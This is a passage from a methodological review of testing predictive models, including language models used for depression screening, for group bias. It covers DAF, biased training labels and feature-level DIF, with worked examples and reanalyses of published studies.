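The same caution applies to *Examining the Algorithmic Fairness in Predicting High School Dropouts* (Pan and Zhang, 2024), which recommends that researchers report the range of thresholds at which a model is free of DAF. Pan and Zhang trained models on 80% of a sample of 17,332 American students and tested them on the rest. A neural network that used race and gender as features showed DAF between black and white students at thresholds below about 0.51, but none between girls and boys. When they removed race and gender, the racial DAF almost disappeared, but DAF by gender appeared at thresholds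 from about 0.48 to 0.63.

Their range of thresholds is useful to a school that has to choose one, but an analyst can always find a range without DAF by raising the threshold far enough, because an algorithm that flags nobody has no DAF.

### Choosing the fair attribute

Unlike the matching variable in a DIF analysis, W need not stand for any construct. Suk and Han leave the choice of W to researchers' knowledge of the subject, and researchers can reasonably disagree. Suk and Han treated poverty as a characteristic to protect, whereas Pan and Zhang included socioeconomic status in the fair attribute because it strongly predicts dropping out. Under Pan and Zhang's choice, a model could flag poor students much more often than rich students with the same grades and still have no DAF.

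The choice also affects comparisons between other groups. Suk and Han note that schools typically recommend retention for slow academic progress or developmental immaturity, but their W contains only test scores. If boys are less mature on average than girls with the same scores, the algorithm could show DAF by gender because it takes maturity into account. Adding a measure of maturity to W might remove the DAF, but this would be a mistake if the measure relies on teachers' ratings and teachers rate boys as less mature than they are.

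Finding DAF therefore does not show what causes it. *Equality, Equity, and Causality in Fairness Research* (2026) makes the same point about DIF, arguing that such methods can detect disparities but cannot show how they arise. The commentary recommends causal models, which require assumptions about how group membership affects the other variables.

Suk and Han suggest that researchers who know little about the subject choose W partly by how well variables predict the decision. This seems risky. A pupil's neighbourhood might predict retention well only because it is closely related to race, and including it in W would then hide the disparity the test is meant to find.

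DAF is evidence of measurement bias only if W is a good measure of the construct. For example, a clinic might use a depression model to decide whom to invite for an interview. If W is a reliable and unbiased clinical rating of depression, DAF suggests that equally depressed people from different groups have different chances of being invited. If W is the number of previous appointments, the test mainly compares people with similar access to care.

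### Groups that overlap

An algorithm can disadvantage black women even if it treats women and men similarly on average, and black and white people similarly on average. *Evaluating Intersectional Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making Using Intersectional Differential Algorithmic Functioning* (Suk and Han, 2024) extended DAF to such cases. It defines interactive DAF as a disparity for one characteristic that depends on another, after accounting for W. Suppose that being female lowers the log-odds of a favourable decision by 0.2 among white people, and being black lowers them by 0.3 among men. Without an interaction, black women's log-odds would be 0.5 lower than white men's, so a difference of 0.9 would be interactive DAF.

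Three adapted methods can test several subgroups at once for differential algorithmic functioning (DAF). A generalised Mantel-Haenszel test can detect an overall difference but cannot identify its type. A generalised logistic regression can test for interactive DAF directly. A regularised version penalises DAF effects, as regularised DIF models do.

In simulations with four subgroups of 500 people each, the logistic test detected interactive DAF 80% of the time, compared with 44% to 48% for the regularised versions. With 1,000 people in each subgroup, the detection rates rose to 98% for the logistic test and 78% to 83% for the regularised versions. The regularised versions raised fewer false alarms. Most analysts will struggle to find even 500 people in each intersecting group.

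Suk and Han also compared 3,627 white boys, 670 black boys, 3,391 white girls and 663 black girls in the retention data. They found DAF at every threshold from 0.20 to 0.30. Logistic regression found no interactive DAF, while the regularised method found it at some thresholds. This disagreement is hard to resolve because so few pupils were retained. At the average rate of about 4%, only about 26 of the black girls would have repeated kindergarten.

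In a second example, which gave a clearer result, Suk and Han examined an existing algorithm that recommended which Colombian students should join a programme that pays families who meet conditions such as school attendance. The algorithm recommended 59.4% of girls who were older than usual for their grade, but about 75% of each of the other three groups (older boys, and girls and boys who were not older). Comparing all girls with all boys would have shown a gap of only about four percentage points, 71% against 75%.

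The fair attribute was the poverty index that Colombia uses to decide who receives social programmes. Among the poorest students, all four groups had similar chances of a recommendation. As the index rose, indicating less poverty, older girls' chances fell sharply while the other groups' chances stayed fairly stable. The algorithm therefore had both nonuniform and interactive DAF.

### Searching for groups with FairTree

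Intersectional DAF still requires the analyst to choose which characteristics to combine. Rudolf Debelak's *FairTree* proposes a method that searches for subgroups as Rasch trees do, but looks for changes in a model's errors instead of in item difficulty.

The version that Debelak recommends uses a fluctuation test. For each person i, the error R_i is the prediction minus the label. The analyst sorts people by a background variable, such as age, and calculates a running total of the errors:

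S_k = Σ(R_i − R̄) / (σ√n)

The sum covers the first k people in the sorted list, R̄ is the average error of all n people, and σ is the standard deviation of the errors. If errors do not depend on age, the running total stays fairly close to zero. If it ever moves more than 1.358 from zero, the result is significant at the 5% level.

Suppose a model marks 600 pupils' essays and scores the 240 pupils under 15 too low by 0.3 on average. It marks older pupils correctly on average, and errors have a standard deviation of 0.5 within each age group. The average error across all 600 is −0.12, so each younger pupil lowers the running total by about 0.18 before scaling. After all 240 younger pupils, S is about −3.4, far beyond the limit. It then rises towards zero as the older pupils are added, so its lowest point shows that the errors change at age 15.

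The full algorithm works as follows:

1. It runs this test for each background variable. For a variable with several unordered categories, it uses half the data to rank the categories by average error and the other half for the test.
2. It runs a similar test on the squared errors, after removing any difference in average error, to check whether predictions scatter more widely for some people.
3. It adjusts for the number of tests and splits the sample at the clearest change.
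4. It repeats these steps within each part until it finds no further significant change or the parts become too small.

Debelak also tested a version that shuffles people between groups 5,000 times to see how large a difference in average squared error chance would produce. The table compares both versions with SliceLine, an existing method for finding subgroups with large errors. Each simulated data set had 500 people in two equal groups, and the table gives the percentage of data sets in which each method flagged something. SliceLine flagged nothing at its default setting, so the table shows its results at a more sensitive setting.

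| Difference in average error | Fluctuation test | Shuffling test | SliceLine |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3% | 4% | 26% |
| 0.1 | 24% | 7% | 25% |
| 0.2 | 94% | 9% | 34% |
| 0.3 | 100% | 35% | 66% |
| 0.4 | 100% | 88% | 96% |

The shuffling test is weak here because a small shift in the errors hardly changes the average squared error. If the errors have a standard deviation of 0.5, a shift of 0.2 raises the average squared error only from 0.25 to 0.29.

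When the model penalised only boys writing on one topic, the fluctuation test found the affected variables in all 200 simulated data sets. Separate checks by gender and topic could understate this pattern. The test was less reliable for small groups. When a minority of 100 out of 500 people had scores that were wrong by an extra 0.25, it detected the problem 91% of the time, but with a minority of 50 it did so only 32% of the time.

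The fluctuation test can also point to the wrong variable when background variables are related. In another simulation, the model penalised one essay topic, and boys and girls tended to choose different topics. The test always flagged something but identified topic as the cause only 66% of the time.

Debelak then applied the method to a model that predicts whether Americans earn more than $50,000 a year, after adding artificial errors to its predictions. The fluctuation test detected an error of 0.35 for people under 25 and extra noise for people working more than 55 hours a week. But it classified each as a change in both the average and the spread of the errors, probably because even trivial changes are statistically significant in a sample of about 9,000. When Debelak grouped ages by decade, the method placed the age split at 35 instead of 25.

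More seriously, the method compares average errors without matching people on the label. If a model's predictions are closer to the average than the labels are, groups that differ in average θ will have different average errors even without measurement bias, as with the noisy model that Loukina and colleagues simulated. Debelak's simulations do not address this, because they centre predictions on the labels and give every group the same distribution of labels. After each split, an analyst should therefore regress predictions on labels in each part, allowing for error in the labels, to check whether people with the same θ get different predictions in the two parts.

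## What happens when the labels are biased?

Testing a model's predictions for group bias requires a fair matching variable, and analysts often use the label. Labels for psychological constructs usually come from questionnaires, and *The Dire Disregard of Measurement Invariance Testing in Psychological Science* found that psychologists rarely check questionnaires for invariance. A model trained on biased labels can reproduce their bias, and comparing its predictions with those labels will not reveal it.

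### How a model learns the bias

Suppose a questionnaire gives every woman four points more than an equally depressed man. If we ignore random error and measure θ in questionnaire points, the label is

y = θ + 4G

where G is 1 for women and 0 for men. Developers usually train models of continuous scores to make the average squared error as small as possible. The best prediction for a set of features, x, is then the average label of people with those features:

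E(y | x) = E(θ | x) + 4 × P(woman | x)

The first term is the best estimate of the person's depression. The second adds the questionnaire's bias in proportion to the probability that someone with these features is a woman. A model can therefore learn the bias even without sex as a feature, because other features, such as the pitch of a voice, can reveal a person's sex.

The table shows how much bias a model would learn from training data in which half the people were women, both sexes were equally depressed on average, and one voice feature, unrelated to depression, indicated sex.

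| How often the voice feature indicates the right sex | Average points added for women | Average points added for men | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.0 | 2.0 | 0 |
| 80% | 2.7 | 1.3 | 1.4 |
| 95% | 3.6 | 0.4 | 3.2 |
| 100% | 4.0 | 0 | 4.0 |

In the first row, the voice feature predicts gender no better than chance. The model gives everyone two points too many, but it treats equally depressed men and women alike. In the second row, the model adds 3.2 points for a typically female voice and 0.8 for a typically male one. The average gap between women and men is only 1.4 points because some women have typically male voices and some men have typically female ones.

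Biased labels can make a model treat equally depressed people differently by group only if the features differ by group among those people. Video and speech contain many clues to sex, age and ethnicity, so models that use them are especially vulnerable to this bias. Adding features can help a model measure depression more accurately but also lead it to reproduce the label bias more closely.

A model trained on total scores inherits the net bias in the total, not the DIF in each item. On the Mini-Mental State Examination, the item biases between English and Spanish speakers nearly cancelled out, so a model trained on the total would inherit little bias. A model trained only on the items on naming the season, state and city would inherit much more.

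### Why the usual checks miss it

The table shows how many more points each of two hypothetical models gives women than men. Neither model makes random errors. One reproduces the biased questionnaire scores exactly, and the other predicts depression itself.

| Model | Gap among equally depressed people | Gap among people with the same label |
|---|---|---|
| Reproduces the questionnaire | 4 | 0 |
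| Predicts depression itself | 0 | −4 |

If a woman and a man both have a label of 24, her θ is 20 and his is 24, so he is more depressed. The fair model gives them 20 and 24, so it appears to be biased against women, while the biased model passes the test. The fair model also looks less accurate, because its prediction differs from the label by four points for every woman. A developer who chose between the models by accuracy would choose the biased one.

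Testing a model on new people does not help detect bias in its training labels if the new labels come from the same questionnaire. Žliobaitė (2026), in *What Do Learned Models Measure?*, points out that people who use a trained model as a measuring instrument implicitly expect it to turn observations into scores in the same way wherever the measured quantity is the same. Measuring accuracy against biased labels does not test that expectation. An analyst needs to either test the questionnaire's items for bias or use another measure of the construct that does not share the questionnaire's bias.

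### Training on corrected scores

Another option is to correct the labels before training. *Predicting psychological constructs from biased measurements* examined this in a simulation, which suits the question because the researchers set each person's true θ and can therefore see errors that the labels would hide. They compared two ways of turning non-invariant questionnaire data into labels:

- **Single-group factor scores** come from one factor model fitted to everybody, which ignores the lack of invariance.
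- **Aligned factor scores** come from alignment, which looks for the solution with the fewest important differences between groups.

Models trained on single-group scores reproduced the measurement bias in their predictions. Aligned scores could improve the predictions, but only under certain conditions.

Research on alignment suggests that those conditions are likely to include most items being nearly invariant. Suppose five items each have a loading of 0.8, and four of them have intercepts 0.4 higher for women than for men. If men and women are equally depressed, single-group scores would put women about 0.4 units of θ too high, because the average item is biased by 0.32 and 0.32 / 0.8 = 0.4. Alignment would treat the four biased items as fair and the fair item as biased. Its scores would put women 0.5 units too high, so the correction would make the labels worse.

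The groups also need to be large. *IRT studies of many groups* describes simulations in which errors grew as groups became smaller or more numerous, or as more parameters differed between them. With 60 groups, results were satisfactory when each group had 1,000 people and no more than 20% of the parameters differed. In some of these simulations, the researchers judged alignment by the correlation between the estimated and true group averages, which had to be at least 0.98. This standard is sensible for ranking 60 countries but useless for comparing men with women, because a correlation between two pairs of numbers can only be 1 or −1. For labels, the size of the difference between groups matters as well as their ranking.

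Even a correct measurement model can produce biased labels. *Are Factor Scores Measurement Invariant?* proves that factor scores computed by the popular regression method are generally not invariant, sometimes even when every item is. The method shrinks its estimates of θ towards an average to allow for error. If the model estimates a separate average for each group, each group's scores shrink towards that group's average.

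For example, suppose the scores have a reliability of 0.8 and the average θ is 0.5 for women and 0 for men. A woman with a θ of 1 has an expected score of 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9, while a man with the same θ has one of 0.8. In the earlier example, one biased item in a five-item scale also made women look 0.1 units more depressed than they were, so correcting the DIF could leave about as much bias in the labels as it removed.

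Perfect labels would not entirely prevent group bias. If women are more depressed on average and the features reveal sex, the most accurate model will use sex to improve its estimates of depression. It will then tend to give a woman a higher prediction than an equally depressed man.

### Health costs as a label for health

The American health-care algorithm mentioned earlier, which underestimated how ill black patients were, was trained on a biased label. Insurers used it to select patients for extra care, and it affected millions of people. It predicted costs, but the health system spent less on black patients because they had less access to care. In 2019, Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues found that patients with the same score had similar costs whatever their race, so comparing scores with the label revealed no bias. The bias appeared only when the researchers compared scores with measures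 of health instead.

As with psychological constructs, no single measure captures health completely. Boeschoten, van Kesteren and colleagues (2021), in *Achieving Fair Inference Using Error-Prone Outcomes*, reanalysed the data with the latent health variable mentioned earlier, which they based on eight indicators: the number of active chronic conditions, blood pressure, the severity of diabetes, the severity of anaemia, kidney function, cholesterol, total health-care costs and avoidable costs. A MIMIC model related these indicators to latent health, and latent health to patient information from the year before.

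They compared three risk scores. The replicated score imitated the commercial algorithm and had a rank correlation of 0.82 with it. To make the corrected score, they included race when estimating how the features predicted costs, then entered every patient as black when calculating the scores. Two patients who differed only in race therefore got the same score. The latent score used the same correction but predicted latent health instead of costs.

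The table gives the difference in the number of chronic conditions between white and black patients with the same score. A negative number means that white patients had fewer.

| Risk score | Difference in chronic conditions | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Replicated | −0.963 | −1.063 to −0.864 |
| Corrected on cost alone | −0.577 | −0.677 to −0.478 |
| Latent health | −0.051 | −0.113 to 0.012 |

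Correcting the cost predictions removed only about 40% of the difference. The features included patients' past use of care, and a model that predicts spending gives weight to those features even if they understate black patients' needs. Predicting latent health presumably shifts some of that weight to features that predict illness.

The same method could work for depression. A developer might combine a questionnaire total, a clinician's rating and a relative's report, then train the model to predict the latent variable behind them. Three questionnaires completed by the same person would be less useful, because if men understate their symptoms on all three, the latent variable's estimated value will be too low for them too.

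The method also assumes that indicators are unrelated among people with the same θ. This assumption is doubtful for the health data, because avoidable costs are presumably part of total costs. This overlap can make the latent variable reflect spending more and health less.

### How far can the DIF estimates be trusted?

Boeschoten and colleagues also tested the indicators for DIF. When they allowed costs to differ by race at equal latent health, white patients' costs were 21.9% higher than black patients' (confidence interval 18.7% to 25.2%), a difference of 0.198 on a natural-log scale. They then applied the same procedure to the other indicators.

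| Indicator | White patients minus black patients, at equal latent health |
|---|---|
| Active chronic conditions | 0.453 |
| Anaemia (haematocrit) | 0.250 |
| Health-care costs (log) | 0.198 |
| Kidney failure (creatinine) | −0.019 |
| Avoidable costs (log) | −0.052 |
| Cholesterol | −0.235 |
| Blood pressure | −0.262 |
| Diabetes severity (blood sugar) | −0.343 |

The table here follows the paper's text, in which white patients had higher costs, although the paper's caption to these estimates gives the opposite direction. The indicators have different units, so the sizes of the estimates do not show which indicator is most biased.

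The researchers appear to have tested one indicator at a time. If so, each estimate rests on the assumption that the other seven indicators are fair. But all eight confidence intervals exclude zero, so each result contradicts the assumption behind the others. With tens of thousands of patients, bias in one indicator can easily create small but statistically significant DIF in the rest. This could explain the results for kidney failure and avoidable costs.

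The direction of the larger estimates varies with the source of the data. At equal latent health, white patients had more recorded conditions and higher total costs, both of which depend on seeing doctors. Black patients had higher blood pressure, blood sugar and cholesterol, which come from measurements and laboratory tests. Haematocrit probably fits the pattern too, because low values indicate anaemia. The tests may be fair and the records may understate black patients' illness because black patients receive less care, or the records may be fair and the tests may exaggerate that illness. An analyst cannot tell from the model which explanation is right. The arithmetic items raised the same problem, since whether they showed DIF depended on which items the analyst trusted.

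Unequal access to care makes the first explanation more plausible. But if that explanation is correct, latent health also understates black patients' illness, because it is defined partly by the records, and the 21.9% difference is too small. For example, if black patients were enough sicker than estimated to raise their expected log costs by 0.1, the difference at equal health would be about 35%. If they were healthier by the same amount, it would be about 10%. The published confidence interval accounts for sampling error but not for possible bias in the estimates of latent health.

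The uncertainty also affects the best result for the latent score. The researchers concluded that the risk scores could be made fairer without allowing for DIF, but they judged fairness by the number of chronic conditions, which showed strong DIF. If white patients have more recorded conditions than equally healthy black patients, then black patients are sicker than white patients with the same number of conditions. The near-zero difference of −0.051 would then mean that black patients were still sicker than white patients with the same risk score.

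An analyst could examine this by estimating DIF in several indicators at once, using only the most trusted ones as anchors, and then repeating the analysis with different anchors. If white patients had higher costs at equal health under every reasonable choice of anchors, the conclusion would have much stronger support than any single estimate can provide.

### One measurement model or one for each group?

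Kraus and Kern (2024), in *Measurement Modeling of Predictors and Outcomes in Algorithmic Fairness*, created labels and features using either a single measurement model for all groups or a separate model for each group, and compared the results. Because of how they designed the simulations, their results seem to favour ignoring differences between groups in how the indicators work.

Kraus and Kern simulated 61 data sets of 1,000 people each, in which health depended on three observed health indicators and a latent cost variable. The gap in latent costs between the two racial groups ranged from zero to very large across the data sets. Kraus and Kern estimated each person's latent health and latent costs with a shared model and with separate models. They then predicted health with lasso regression, which drops features that add little. To check the results, they compared the health of black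 and white people with the same risk score.

When costs came from separate models, the risk scores became less fair as the racial difference in costs grew. Using a shared model for costs largely prevented this, particularly when the label also came from a shared model. Leaving costs out of the label did not change this pattern. In further simulations, separate models for costs also led to larger prediction errors as the groups became more different. When one group made up only about 15% of the sample, prediction errors grew the most for that group.

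Kraus and Kern explain that separate models erase the difference between groups. Each group gets its own scale, centred on its own average. Suppose average latent costs are 0.5 in one group and −0.5 in the other. A person with latent costs of 0.5 would score 0 in the first group and 1 in the second. Two people with the same latent costs would get different scores because they belong to different groups, so the procedure turns impact into measurement bias.

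In these simulations, the indicators also worked identically in both groups, so the separate models had no bias to remove and a shared model was correct by design. The results therefore show that erasing real differences is harmful, but they don't show whether ignoring DIF is safe.

Alignment is designed to keep real differences between the groups' averages, but Kraus and Kern did not test it. The table shows how each approach would affect labels from the five-item depression scale if all loadings are 0.8 and biased items have intercepts 0.4 higher for women. The calculations leave out random error and shrinkage. Each entry is the error in women's scores compared with those of equally depressed men.

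| Approach | Women's average θ is 0.5 higher, one biased item | No difference in θ, four biased items |
|---|---|---|
| One shared model | About 0.1 | About 0.4 |
| Separate models, each centred on zero | −0.5 | 0 |
| Alignment | 0 | 0.5 |

The error from separate models equals the real difference between the groups, while the error from a shared model equals the net bias in the items. To choose between them, we need to know which is larger. Alignment is a way to determine this by assuming that most items are fair. Separate models have the smaller error in the last column only because the groups happen to be equally depressed.

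The real data that Kraus and Kern analysed do little to settle the matter. They used about 48,000 records from the data that Obermeyer and colleagues had released, and defined latent health by six health indicators, excluding costs. Lasso regression chose the shared cost score over the separate one. But when they removed the shared score and let the regression use the separate one, the average squared error hardly changed, rising from 1.005 to 1.008 for black patients and from 0.5751 to 0.5755 for white patients. The error was much larger for black patients with either score.

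Their risk scores can also be checked against more than the number of chronic conditions. Black and white patients with the same score had similar cholesterol levels, kidney function and numbers of chronic conditions, but black patients had higher blood pressure and blood sugar, in line with the direction of the DIF estimates above. Removing costs from the definition of health therefore did not make all the remaining indicators agree.

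*Adjusting Group Intercept and Slope Bias in Predictive Equations* takes a stricter view of such choices, arguing that neither ignoring a lack of invariance nor using a measurement model that differs between groups is justified when making decisions about people. The objection to different models is strongest when an organisation uses them to score the people it is judging, because two people who give the same answers can then get different scores. It is weaker when developers use such a model only to prepare training labels. They need to know the group of each person in the training data, but the finished model can score everyone with the same formula without knowing their group.

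## Can a model's inputs be tested like the items of a questionnaire?

A model trained on fair labels can still be biased if its features work differently across groups. An analyst can check this by treating each feature as a questionnaire item. For example, a model that predicts depression might use how often people say "I", "me" and "my" as a feature, because many studies have found that depressed people use these words more. The feature has DIF if equally depressed people in two groups use these words at different rates.

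The regression is the same as for an item, with the feature in place of the answer:

x = β0 + β1θ + β2G + β3θG + e

Here x is the feature and e is the part of x that the other terms do not explain. As before, β2 and β3 show whether there is uniform or nonuniform DIF, and analysts use a questionnaire score in place of θ.

DIF in a feature matters only if the model uses that feature. In the simplest kind of model that Tay and colleagues describe, the prediction is a weighted sum of the features. The gap between the groups' average predictions at a given θ is then each feature's gap multiplied by its weight, added up over all the features:

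gap = Σ w_j(β2_j + β3_jθ)

Suppose a model adds two points to its depression score for each percentage point of a person's words that are "I", "me" or "my". In the reference group, these words make up 4% of the total when depression is zero, and the share rises by 0.1 percentage points for each point of depression. In the focal group, the share is 5% at every level of depression.

| Depression | Reference group's use | Focal group's use | Focal group's gap in the prediction |
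|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4% | 5% | +2 |
| 10 | 5% | 5% | 0 |
| 20 | 6% | 5% | −2 |

The model overstates depression in healthy members of the focal group and understates it in severely depressed ones. Other features can offset these errors or make them worse. If the model also adds four points for each percentage point of sad words, and the focal group uses 0.5 percentage points fewer of them at every level of depression, its predictions for that group fall by two points. The gaps in the table then become 0, −2 and −4.

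In a more complex model, the effect of one feature can depend on the others, so the analyst has to change the feature's values and recalculate the predictions.

### Where features differ from items

A depression questionnaire may have 20 items, but a model that predicts depression from language can have thousands of features. Testing 2,000 features at the 5% level would produce about 100 false alarms even if none had DIF. Features also overlap. A count of "I" and a count of all first-person pronouns carry nearly the same information, so a training algorithm can put the weight on either one, or split it, with little effect on the predictions. The analyst therefore learns little about the model from DIF in one feature without adding up the effects of all the features.

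Analysts can't match people on a total score, as they do with questionnaires, because the sum of thousands of word counts mostly reflects how much a person writes. They also have no reason to assume that most features are free of DIF and can serve as anchors. The matching variable has to come from outside the model's inputs, and its measurement errors can look like DIF. Suppose the share of first-person words truly rises by 0.1 percentage points per point of depression in both groups, but the depression questionnaire used for matching has a reliability of 0.9 in one group and 0.6 in the other. Regressing the word share on the questionnaire score will give slopes of 0.09 and 0.06, which look like nonuniform DIF.

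Some features predict depression without being caused by it. Losing a job can make people depressed, so a model may learn to count words about unemployment. If one group has a higher unemployment rate, its members may write about unemployment more than equally depressed people in the other group. The feature then has DIF, and the model will tend to score the first group too high, even though the word count is accurate. Words about treatment raise a similar problem. *Language, Speech, and Facial Expression Features for Artificial Intelligence–Based Detection of Cancer Survivors' Depression* (2021) lists "therapy" and "side effects" among the words that can reveal depression, but people without access to care have less reason to use them.

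For these reasons, Villarreal-Zegarra, Paredes-Gonzales and García-Serna (2026) call features "candidate indicators" in *Psychometric applications of generative artificial intelligence*. They reserve "psychometric measure" for systems with evidence of validity, including evidence about measurement invariance where researchers compare groups.

The analogy is weakest for neural networks. A language model such as BERT turns a text into hundreds of numbers called an embedding. An analyst can test each number for DIF, but the numbers aren't labeled, and a retrained network may represent the same information differently. A positive result is therefore hard to interpret, and testing the final predictions is more useful.

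Named features are still worth studying. *Depression Detection at the Point of Care* (2026) used recordings of primary care visits to compare a large language model with a simple regression on counts of word categories. The language model scored 0.51 and the regression 0.50 on a measure of how well each found depressed patients without raising false alarms, where 1 is perfect.

### Depression, language and race

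The 2021 review of depression in cancer survivors reported that the link between depression and first-person singular pronouns was weak but well replicated. It cited a meta-analysis suggesting that the link was equally strong across ages, genders and contexts, but race had received little attention.

Rai, Stade and colleagues (2024), in *Key language markers of depression on social media depend on race*, tested whether the link also held for black Americans. They recruited 2,179 black and white English speakers in the United States, who shared their Facebook posts and completed the PHQ-9, a nine-item depression questionnaire scored from 0 to 27. The researchers excluded people who had written fewer than 300 words, then matched black and white participants on age and gender, which left 434 in each group. About three-quarters were women, and the average PHQ-9 score was 7.4, which indicates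 mild depression.

The researchers then regressed each language marker on depression, race and their interaction, which is the test for feature-level DIF described above. Use of "I", "me" and "my" rose with depression among white participants but not among black participants. Black participants used these words more overall, and their use varied from person to person about as much as white participants' use did, so a lack of variation does not explain the result.

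Rai and colleagues also examined 23 topics, or groups of related words, that expressed negative emotion and were associated with depression in the whole sample. Five showed DIF by race. Each was related to depression among white participants but not black participants. These five topics concerned belonging and being an outsider, anxiety about being an outsider, self-criticism, worthlessness, and despair. The other 18 showed no significant difference.

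Finally, the researchers trained separate models on each group's posts and tested both models on each group. The table gives the correlation between predicted and actual PHQ-9 scores.

| Features | Trained on | Tested on white users | Tested on black users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words, phrases and topics | White users | 0.39 | 0.13 |
| Words, phrases and topics | Black users | 0.20 | 0.13 |
| BERT embeddings | White users | 0.35 | 0.10 |
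| BERT embeddings | Black users | 0.16 | 0.06 |

Training on black users' posts did not solve the problem, as it should have if the only cause were that the first model had learned weights suited to white users. The features themselves therefore seem to have carried less information about black users' PHQ-9 scores. A narrower range of depression among black participants would also lower the correlations, but it is unlikely to explain the whole difference between 0.39 and 0.13, because the standard deviation of their PHQ-9 scores would have to be less than a third of white participants'.

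The result also depends on whether the PHQ-9 works equally well in both groups. Rai and colleagues cite two earlier studies that found it invariant across racial groups, but they did not test for invariance in their own sample. An unreliable questionnaire would flatten the slope for pronouns, but only one that was almost pure noise would remove the slope entirely.

Systematic bias is harder to dismiss. *Ability to detect depression in ethnic minority groups* (2026) studied a different instrument, a short diagnostic interview, among 175,241 people in the United Kingdom. Among people with a history of depression, the interview was less likely to detect it in black and South Asian participants than in white participants. Black participants also had about half the odds of reporting prolonged sadness. If the PHQ-9 missed depressed black Americans in the same way, some participants with low scores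 would be depressed, which would hide real links between their language and their depression.

Rai and colleagues wrote that their matching ruled out other explanations, but they matched people only on age and gender. Differences in education, income or use of Facebook could account for some of what they attributed to race.

### Is it the people, the setting or the model?

Rai and colleagues suggested that depression may not show in black people's language, or may show in markers they did not examine, such as tone of voice. Other researchers called the first suggestion premature in two published replies.

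De Freitas (2024), in *Do "Black individuals" really display no linguistic markers of depression?*, argued that the results may reflect Facebook more than black people's language, because posts are public and people who face prejudice may show signs of mental illness only in private.

A later study, *Depressive Symptoms Are Associated with Linguistic Features of Negative but Not Positive Autobiographical Narratives* (2026), makes this more plausible. It found that the markers depend on what people write about. If black users posted less often about bad experiences, their posts would contain fewer signs of depression, even if the two groups described bad experiences in the same way.

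De Freitas also noted that BERT was trained on books and Wikipedia, and that newer models may work better on black people's writing. Wang (2024), in *Large language models for depression prediction*, criticized Rai and colleagues for using BERT's embeddings as fixed inputs, since fine-tuning (training the network further on the task itself) usually works better. But BERT's weaknesses can't explain the main result, because the words, phrases and topics produced the same pattern and predicted depression slightly better than the embeddings in every comparison.

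Wang also found it odd that the models trained on black users performed better on white users, but chance could explain this. With 434 people in each group, a difference as large as that between 0.20 and 0.13 would occur about a quarter of the time if the true correlations were equal. Chance is a poor explanation for the difference between 0.39 and 0.13, which is about four standard errors.

Junias, Kini and Chaspari (2025), in *Assessing Algorithmic Bias in Language-Based Depression Detection*, found a different pattern in transcripts of clinical interviews, with the eight-item PHQ-8 as the label. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the shares of depressed and non-depressed people that a model classifies correctly. A network pretrained on text about mental health and then fine-tuned scored 0.71 for African American participants and 0.75 for white participants. GPT-4o-mini, a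 small OpenAI model given one example, scored 0.84 for African American participants and 0.66 for white participants.

Adding a list of signs of depression, including first-person pronouns, to the prompt hardly changed GPT-4o-mini's scores. This suggests that the scores did not depend much on whether the prompt mentioned these pronouns, the marker that failed for black Facebook users.

These results are consistent with the argument that private settings reveal more, but they are weak evidence for it. Only nine African American participants were depressed, so changing the classification of one of them would change the balanced accuracy by almost 0.06. Junias and colleagues reported that the racial differences were highly significant, but they calculated this from 20 repeated runs on the same people. The test therefore shows that the differences were stable across runs, but not that they would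 appear in a new sample.

Other research is unlikely to settle the question soon. *Use and Performance of Language-based Artificial Intelligence (AI) Models to Screen for Depressive Disorders* (2026) includes a table of ten studies of language-based screening, five of which used the same collection of interviews or its extended version. In *Large Language Models for Mental Health Prediction* (2026), Bleuze, Fort and colleagues reviewed 201 studies published from 2019 to 2024 and concluded that the field had covered bias only lightly.

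Race can also affect markers of other conditions. *Automated speech and language markers of longitudinal changes in psychosis symptoms* (2025) tested whether the links between speech and symptoms varied by race or gender. None varied by gender, but a score that combined several speech features had a different relationship with two groups of symptoms in white participants than in all other participants.

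### The same feature in another language

The pronoun marker may also fail because of grammar. *Automated Speech Analysis for Screening and Monitoring Bipolar Depression* (2025) found no significant association between first-person singular pronouns and depression severity in Korean patients. Korean speakers often leave out "I" when the subject is clear. However, all the patients had bipolar disorder, which could also have weakened the association.

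*Detecting depression of Chinese microblog users via text analysis* (2023) likewise found that these pronouns contributed little. Depressed users often left out the subject of a sentence, and Chinese speakers sometimes use "I" to express closeness to the person they are addressing, so the word does not always indicate self-focus. Because each study covered only one language, neither directly tested for DIF.

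Researchers testing large language models don't need a matching variable if they present the same content in two languages. *Language Shapes Mental Health Evaluations in Large Language Models* (2026) had GPT-4o and Qwen3 classify the severity of depression in English and Chinese versions of the same social media posts. GPT-4o's accuracy was almost the same in both languages, at 0.446 in English and 0.433 in Chinese. But the models were less likely to choose the higher severity levels in Chinese, especially for the more severe cases. Since the content was the same, this difference comes from how the models handle the two languages or from imperfect translation, not from differences between the people who wrote the posts.

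### Asking the model for item scores

Analysts can avoid many of the problems with features by testing more detailed outputs instead. The model can predict a person's answer to each item of a depression questionnaire, or rate several aspects of depression, rather than produce a single score. These outputs are few, have clear meanings and are all supposed to reflect θ, so an analyst can fit a multi-group factor model to them and test the usual levels of invariance.

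In *Explaining GPTs' Schema of Depression*, Ganesan, Eijsbroek and colleagues (2024) obtained suitable ratings from essays in which 955 people described whether they had been depressed over the past two weeks. GPT-4 scored all nine PHQ-9 symptoms for each essay, starting with those the writer had mentioned and then inferring the rest. Its scores correlated at 0.70 to 0.81 with standard questionnaires and experts' judgments.

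The researchers also tested the items for DIF, using GPT-4's scores and the same people's own answers as the two groups. They fitted a Rasch model to each set and compared how the symptoms ranked, from those most informative about mild depression to those most informative about severe depression. This shows whether a symptom indicates milder or more severe depression in GPT-4's scores than in people's own answers, but not whether GPT-4 treats men and women alike. The analysis also can't detect nonuniform DIF, because the Rasch model gives every item the same discrimination.

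In a separate analysis, Ganesan and colleagues found that GPT-4 linked suicidal thoughts to other symptoms more weakly than people's own answers did, and overemphasized psychomotor symptoms such as restlessness or slowed movement.

Researchers have also examined the factor structure of personality scores from chatbots. In *How well can an AI chatbot infer personality* (2023), 1,444 students talked to a chatbot for 20 to 30 minutes. The scores inferred from these conversations had a factor structure similar to a questionnaire's, but scores for different traits overlapped too much. *Comparing chatbots to psychometric tests in hiring* (2025) used one question for each facet of personality and found good structural validity for extraversion and conscientiousness, but not for the other three traits. With only 159 participants, the study would have had little power to detect DIF between groups.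 Few studies seem to have fit a multi-group factor model to such outputs to compare demographic groups.

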